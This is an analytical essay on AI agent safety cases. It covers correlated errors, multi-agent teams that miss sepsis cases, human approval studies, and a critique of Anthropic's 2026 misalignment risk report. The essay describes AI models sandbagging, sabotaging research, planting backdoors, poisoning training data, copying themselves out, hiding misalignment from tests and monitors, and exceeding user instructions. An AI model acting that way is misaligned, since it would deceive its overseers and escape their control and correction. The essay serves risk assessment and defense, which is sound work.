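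Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters' errors are equally large and correlate at r, the average of any number of their forecasts is at most as accurate as the average of 1/r independent forecasts. That limit is 1.3 for these models, compared with 5 for people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

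Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Averaging repeated answers from one model removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the random parts of different answers from the same model, so averaging reduces them. But each question also had an error that all the answers shared, which averaging did not reduce.

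These studies measured wrong answers and poor choices, and the correlation between harmful actions may be much lower. But even a low correlation matters over many actions. With a million actions and an error rate of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 10 if the errors are independent. If every pair of actions has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,000. The expected number of errors is 100 in both cases, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the difference.

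### Teams that do worse than one agent

Agents can also affect one another, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

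One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

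The teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part of the work and none took charge of the whole. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points and the explanation fitted less well.

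Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. All the models came from one company, so the remedy may work less well with other companies' models.

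*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the teams could communicate.

| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
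| Queue for software changes | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams could also become passive. On the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

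Most of these failures were poor service rather than serious harm, and the clinic teams did better than the coordinator once they had better instructions. Still, both studies show that the error rate measured on one agent can be far below a team's error rate. A safety case for a team needs tests of that team, with the size and division of work it will have in use.

### Caps, delays and staged rollout

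A hard cap on total damage is the best protection against correlated errors, because it holds however the errors cluster. Like the cap on outgoing data, it has to cover all the agents together, for example through a shared account with $20,000 in it. Spending is easy to cap this way, but the harm from leaked secrets and damaged reputations is not.

Developers can also cap the number of times an agent attempts harmful actions. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and alerts the user. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. If each miss is independent, an agent that makes three such attempts in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The cap limits repeated attempts, but it doesn't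 stop a single harmful action that the classifier allows.

Staged rollout limits how many errors occur before anyone notices a flaw. Suppose a new version makes a $1,000 error in one of every 1,000 actions, and customers generate a million actions a week. Releasing it to 1% of customers for the first week would lead to about ten errors and $10,000 of damage, instead of 1,000 errors and $1 million. Ten errors are probably enough to reveal the problem. But a flaw that appears once in a million actions would have only a 1% chance of showing up that week.

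Delaying execution makes some irreversible actions reversible for a while. For example, a mail server can hold an agent's emails for an hour, but this helps only if someone checks them in that time. Paliskara and colleagues tested a related safeguard in the group-order setting, where agents often checked out before reading messages from the others. They reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

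### How well people review

Human approval is the most common safeguard for irreversible actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, which would seem harmless to a reviewer who didn't know that the agent had copied raw invoices into it.

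| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing reviewers more information clearly helped. Organizing it better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so using it would reduce the expected cost of the billion-dollar error only to about $240 million. Real reviewers may do worse, because they see unsafe requests much less often than the study's participants did and have less reason to stay alert. In a separate test, an automatic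 monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from did better, cutting one agent's completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Letting users set rules in advance did not help them block actions they hadn't requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who wrote standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of those seven than people who approved every action separately. The rule-writers mostly chose the rule "ask", then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

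Frequent prompts also lead people to stop reading them. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which works well for mistakes they can reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval.

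Reviewers have limited attention, so developers should reserve it for the actions that most need review. At 33 seconds each, reviewing a million actions would take about 9,200 hours. Reviewing only the 0.8% that appear irreversible would take 74 hours. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly, but in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky.

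The remaining actions are safe to leave unreviewed only if someone later finds and corrects the errors among them. That requires records, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. Without records, an error can go uncorrected indefinitely, and Christiano's k has no upper limit.

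## How several bounds combine in one safety case

The formula n × ε × ρ limits the expected harm from an agent's errors, but its inputs have to be established separately. The error rate ε comes from testing, and ρ, the most harm one error can cause, usually comes from the agent's permissions. Other bounds also depend on separate evidence or limits. An unverified sandbox, for example, depends on a ceiling on the agent's hacking skill. A safety case that combines several bounds therefore has to state what each one depends on and how that dependency is met.

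### Contracts between the parts of a system

Engineers organize such dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of a system has a contract that states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs when that assumption holds. If each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, engineers can check the parts one at a time and still draw a conclusion about the whole.

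Bensalem and colleagues build their design for the care robot from three such contracts. In their example, a caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check how the residents are, bring water if they need it, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan, which passes through three layers.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot has observed anything. It assumes that an authorized person made the request. It guarantees that the plan visits only authorized rooms, handles the "if they need it" correctly and breaks no rule. A route through a bathroom with the robot's cameras on would fail this check.
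- The operational layer checks current conditions. It assumes that the plan has the user layer's guarantee, and guarantees that the robot stays inside its operating domain. This is the layer that blocks the visit to a closed room and slows the robot in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It assumes that the robot is inside its domain and under the speed limit, and guarantees that it hits nobody and never pushes too hard. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

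Lower layers report problems to the layers above them. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the functional layer reports this to the operational layer, and the user layer may have to produce a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary, because each layer needs information that the one before it lacks. The rules are available before the robot observes the building, the state of the building is available only afterwards, and the robot's exact motion is available only while it moves. The same division suits the invoice agent described earlier, with one check on the user's request, another on the invoice, and a third on the account number at the moment of payment.

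Chains of bounds like this often fail where one part depends on another. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026, Anthropic wrote its instructions to the models assuming that they would have no internet access, but the partner's environments didn't guarantee this. Each side could have checked its own part carefully without finding the problem.

### What 99% per layer adds up to

Suppose each layer's guarantee holds in 99% of tasks. The robot is safe when all three hold, so

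P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

Each of the three layers fails in 1% of tasks. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, so at least one layer fails in 3% of tasks. All three layers therefore work in at least 97% of tasks, whether or not their failures are independent.

Engineers can get an exact figure by measuring the layers in sequence:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

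where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Suppose the user layer's guarantee holds in 9,900 of 10,000 tasks. The robot stays inside its domain in 9,850 of those, and moves safely in 9,830 of the 9,850. The result is 98.3%, again without assuming independence, because engineers measure each layer only on the tasks that went well up to that point. A strong layer can't make up for a weak one. If only 90% of plans are acceptable, the robot can't be safe in more than 90% of tasks, however carefully it moves.

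Another formula by Bensalem and colleagues raises the 97% limit by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, the formula is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. If the layers always fail on the same 1% of tasks, it gives a probability of safety of at least 100%, but the true probability is 99%. Adding only two-thirds of the pair probabilities would correct the formula.

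Calculating the final figure is easier than estimating its inputs. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. If an estimate for the middle layer is off by four percentage points, nearly all of that error passes into the final figure. Like other measured rates, these figures no longer hold once the developer replaces the language model, though the contracts can stay the same.

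Ordinary contracts are also brittle, since a slight breach of an assumption cancels the whole guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the breach. These guarantees require a measure of how far a plan is from an acceptable one, and no such measure exists yet for plans written as text.

### When barriers fail together

Every layer in the robot has to work. Other safety cases use barriers as backups for one another, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Shared causes of failure have opposite effects in the two arrangements. The table gives the probability that each arrangement fails when it has three parts that each fail 1% of the time.

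| Arrangement | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All three must work | 2.97% | 1% |
| One is enough | 0.0001% | 1% |

When failures coincide, the chain is somewhat safer because fewer tasks are affected in total, but the set of backups is 10,000 times as likely to fail. A developer who multiplies three failure rates to get one in a million is therefore relying almost entirely on the assumption that the failures are independent.

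Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make the barriers fail together much more often. Nuclear engineers often call this share the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause common to all the parts. With a beta factor of 5%, the three barriers fail together about 0.05% of the time, 500 times the independent figure. If only one failure in 1,000 has a common cause, the joint rate is still 11 times the independent figure.

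For agents, the most obvious common cause of failure is the language model. If the same model writes the plan, checks it against the rules and judges whether conditions are normal, one misleading document may cause errors in all three steps. Bensalem and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. One is to derive the limits on the robot's movement from a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. The other is to use a different language model in each layer, although leading models are trained on much of the same text, and all the layers still read the same plan.

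A hard spending limit at a bank is a better backup for a language model than a second language model, because a persuasive invoice could fool both models but won't trigger the flaws in the bank's software.

### Which bounds depend on which

The candidate bounds can also be written as contracts. The table lists the main assumption behind each bound, along with another bound or other means that could satisfy that assumption.

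| Bound | Main assumption | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Tests bring out nearly all the model can do | Ceiling on covert capabilities |
| Sandbox | The agent can't find a way through | Ceiling on hacking skill, or a proof |
| Measured failure rate | Real tasks resemble the tests, and failures are visible | Operating domain, ceiling on covert capabilities |
| Uncertainty set from logs | The list of outcomes is complete | Sandbox that blocks everything unlisted |
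| Set of world models | The true model is in the set | Narrow operating domain |
| Distance from a trusted policy | The trusted policy rarely does harm | Its measured failure rate |
| Harm per error times number of errors | Both numbers have known limits | Permissions, measured failure rate |

A safety case may appear to have seven separate supports and have only two, because most chains of dependence in the table end at either a ceiling on covert capabilities or something that software enforces whatever the model does, such as a permission or a proven boundary. For example, capping the agent's distance from an older model requires knowing the older model's failure rate, and relying on that rate requires a ceiling on the older model's covert capabilities. A shield built from logs requires a sandbox, which requires a ceiling on hacking skill, which also requires a ceiling on covert capabilities.

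The argument in the table may also be circular, because evaluators measure hacking skill inside a sandbox that may contain the model only if that skill is low. Assume-guarantee reasoning allows this when each guarantee depends on the others only up to the previous step. If the guarantees hold at the start, they then hold at every later step by induction. Evaluators can arrange this by starting with nearly complete isolation and easy tasks, then adding access as results come in. The induction fails if a new model is so much more skilled than the last that it can escape the sandbox during its first test.

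### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic combined many of these elements in the misalignment part of its August 2026 risk report. The argument covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It concerns catastrophic harm from a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organization, and it considers eight pathways to that harm, which fall into four pairs:

- Safety research: the model quietly holds back effort across many projects, or sabotages particular ones.
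- Future models: it plants backdoors in code to help a later misaligned model, or poisons that model's training data.
- Loss of control: it copies itself out and operates on its own, or keeps running inside the company without permission.
- Other institutions: it undermines research at another well-resourced AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

Anthropic had used the same eight in its February report, under the heading of sabotage.

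As Mowshowitz quotes the report, a computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it and it could plausibly influence the output, even though the output itself may look harmless. Honest mistakes don't count. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists, and *unknown* otherwise. It is *pervasive* if it affects a broad enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears in circumstances narrow enough that training and testing could miss it.

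For misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways, Anthropic adds up the expected harm from three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Each contributes

P × H × U

where P is the probability that this kind exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table shows how Anthropic rates each factor and what the rating rests on.

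| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: observed in tests and use | Low: judged (Claim 2) | Low: judged, with some measurements of safeguards (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low: judged (Claim 3) | Not rated: severe harm assumed possible | Somewhat low: judged (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for P and H together: judged (Claim 4) | Included in P | Low: judged, with some measurements of safeguards (Claim 5) |

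So direct observation settles only one factor, the presence of known misalignment, which is the one rated high. Measurements inform several of the others, but a person still has to judge what a test result implies about a catastrophe.

Claim 2 is that known misalignment does little expected harm. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but interprets this as attempts to finish a task by improper means, with no hidden aim. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In Claim 4, Anthropic extends this to context-dependent misalignment with less confidence. One reason it gives is that a model would have to get many things right to turn such misalignment into a catastrophe.

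Claim 5 relies heavily on monitoring. Anthropic expects a model to need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and expects to notice one of them in time to respond. Claim 6 is only that people are *somewhat* likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disputes even this, because people probably haven't guarded against pervasive misalignment that they haven't detected.

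Two more claims cover what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways sufficiently cover the threat. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses low risk, since anyone attempting it would need both a motive and a way past Anthropic's checks. Many of the other claims assume Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities.

Claim 7 seems the weakest of these. Anthropic supports it mainly by saying that its staff thought carefully and found no other important pathway. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight listed threats is little evidence that an unlisted one has been dealt with, especially when the developer knew the list while designing its defenses. Mowshowitz also points to the incidents at OpenAI, where agents corrupted part of the training process as a side effect of pursuing something else. The pathways are broad enough to include many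 unforeseen routes. For example, a model that copies itself out falls under the fifth pathway whatever its reason. But harm without a misaligned computation falls outside the argument by definition, and a complete safety case would have to bound it separately.

### What rests on Claim 1

Several of the claims treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is none. This inference is sound only to the extent that misconduct would have been observed.

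Imagine 100,000 models that a training process might have produced, of which 10,000 have severe, pervasive misalignment. Suppose 5% of each group, misaligned or not, have covert capabilities strong enough to hide such misalignment from everyone, and tests expose 99% of the misaligned models that can't hide it. Then 595 misaligned models pass, including 500 that can hide their misalignment and 95 that the tests missed by chance. The other 90,000 models all pass too, so a model that passes has about a 0.66% chance of being misaligned. If no model could hide misalignment, the chance would be 0.11%. More testing could expose the 95 but not the 500, so it could not reduce the chance below 0.55%.

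Suppose the safeguards around the model in use are as good as the tests, catching 99% of the misaligned models that can't hide and none that can. The tests have already removed most of the models that the safeguards could catch. Of the 595 misaligned models that remain, the safeguards miss about 501, or 84%. The probability that a model with a clean record is misaligned and also gets past the safeguards is therefore 0.66% times 84%, or about 0.55%. This is 14 times the 0.04% we would get by multiplying 0.66% by the share of all misaligned models that the safeguards miss, which is 595 in 10,000, or about 6%.

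Anthropic's formula avoids this mistake if U means the share of harm that gets through *given* that the misalignment exists and testing missed it. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true but hard to use without a way to measure its factors. Anthropic seems to have partly accounted for the problem by wording Claim 6 more weakly, but "somewhat likely to be mitigated" still sounds better than 84% getting through.

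The same limit affects how evidence adds up within Claim 3. Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

1. Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment.
2. Deliberate attempts to train misaligned models produced nothing subtle enough to escape notice.
3. The training processes behind these particular models were unlikely to produce it.
4. The alignment assessment found no sign of it.

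Anthropic concludes from the first and fourth reasons that the misalignment is unlikely, from the second and third only that it is somewhat unlikely, and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". If the reasons were independent and each cut the odds fivefold, the four would cut the odds 625-fold. If there were also a 5% chance that a model could defeat all four, they would cut the odds only 19-fold. The real limit is probably less severe, because the second and third reasons partly concern how training works, which Anthropic can study without trusting the model's behavior.

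Developers can also miss misconduct by models without strong covert capabilities if no one looks in the right place. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed one of its four break-ins because, in a hurry to disclose, it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. The models in these incidents had not needed any unusual ability to hide. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that learned of these break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure would notice something worse.

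Whoever looks for misconduct must also recognize it. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the minor kinds that developers already find and tolerate. So even if Claim 1 is true, the absence of observed misconduct could be weak evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic says its claims would still have supported the "very low" rating it gave in February. Mowshowitz explains that the company chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased. One reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, which left Anthropic less sure that severe misalignment would appear only when somebody trained for it. The new rating therefore mostly reflects less confidence in the argument, not a discovery that the models were more harmful.

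Mowshowitz thinks the uncertainty alone justifies a rating of "low", and adds that Claim 8 ruled out a better one. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Raising the rating by a step works like a safety margin and was probably the right decision. But the ratings are words, so nobody can tell how large the step is, or whether it is large enough to account for the chance that Claim 1 is false. In the counting example, multiplying carelessly and counting correctly gave results that differed by a factor of 14. If a developer stated even a rough probability for Claim 1, readers could calculate the corresponding gap.

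METR published its review of the argument on October 20. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues, who conducted the review, describe it as relatively lightweight. They agreed to it before Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators, and they expect future reviews to have different terms. They made minor changes after comments from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions.

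METR's agreement gives the rating some support, because experienced critics looked for flaws in the reasoning and still accepted the conclusion. But they had to take Anthropic's data on trust, so their agreement isn't a second measurement. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is even less independent of the subject. Mowshowitz says Claude still raised a substantial concern, that training may have fitted the models to the alignment assessment.

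### Two objections to AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished, and this applies to much of Anthropic's argument. In established safety engineering, designers identify hazards first, turn them into requirements, and collect evidence that each requirement is met as they build. Of Anthropic's four reasons for Claim 3, only the third is directly about how Anthropic made these particular models, and it supports no more than "somewhat unlikely". The rest of the case mostly describes how the finished models behave and what would happen if they misbehaved.

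AI developers can derive requirements for sandboxes, permissions and spending limits from a list of hazards before a new model exists, because these controls are ordinary engineering. The model itself seems different, at least for now. An aircraft designer can calculate a wing's strength from the drawings, but nobody can calculate from a training plan whether a model will be misaligned, so a requirement of "no severe misalignment" would give engineers nothing definite to build to. That difficulty is a poor excuse for not setting requirements for the controls around the model, and the summer's incidents involved gaps in such controls.

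In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* that if AI systems surpass top human experts within a few years, developers probably won't be able to show that the risk is very low. They would have to protect their models from theft by well-resourced governments and rule out that the models are scheming, meaning that they pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Both are very hard to do quickly, and companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to pause until they have done both.

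Events since then mostly support this. Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz reproduces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The August argument also falls well short of high assurance. It includes no numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, and much of it depends on Claim 1.

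Regulators could require such safety cases even if companies wouldn't make them voluntarily, but a legal requirement wouldn't supply the missing evidence. If nobody can rule out scheming, a regulator would have to either forbid the model or accept a weaker case.

A weaker safety case can still reduce risk, even if it wouldn't satisfy an aviation regulator. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but later changed position because the company disclosed alarming facts it had no obligation to reveal. A developer that has to write out its assumptions may also find that two of its safeguards depend on the same assumption, and can then work on a safeguard that doesn't. These benefits are lost if people treat the document as a certificate, which is an easy mistake to make when a company with a model to deploy rates the risk as "low".
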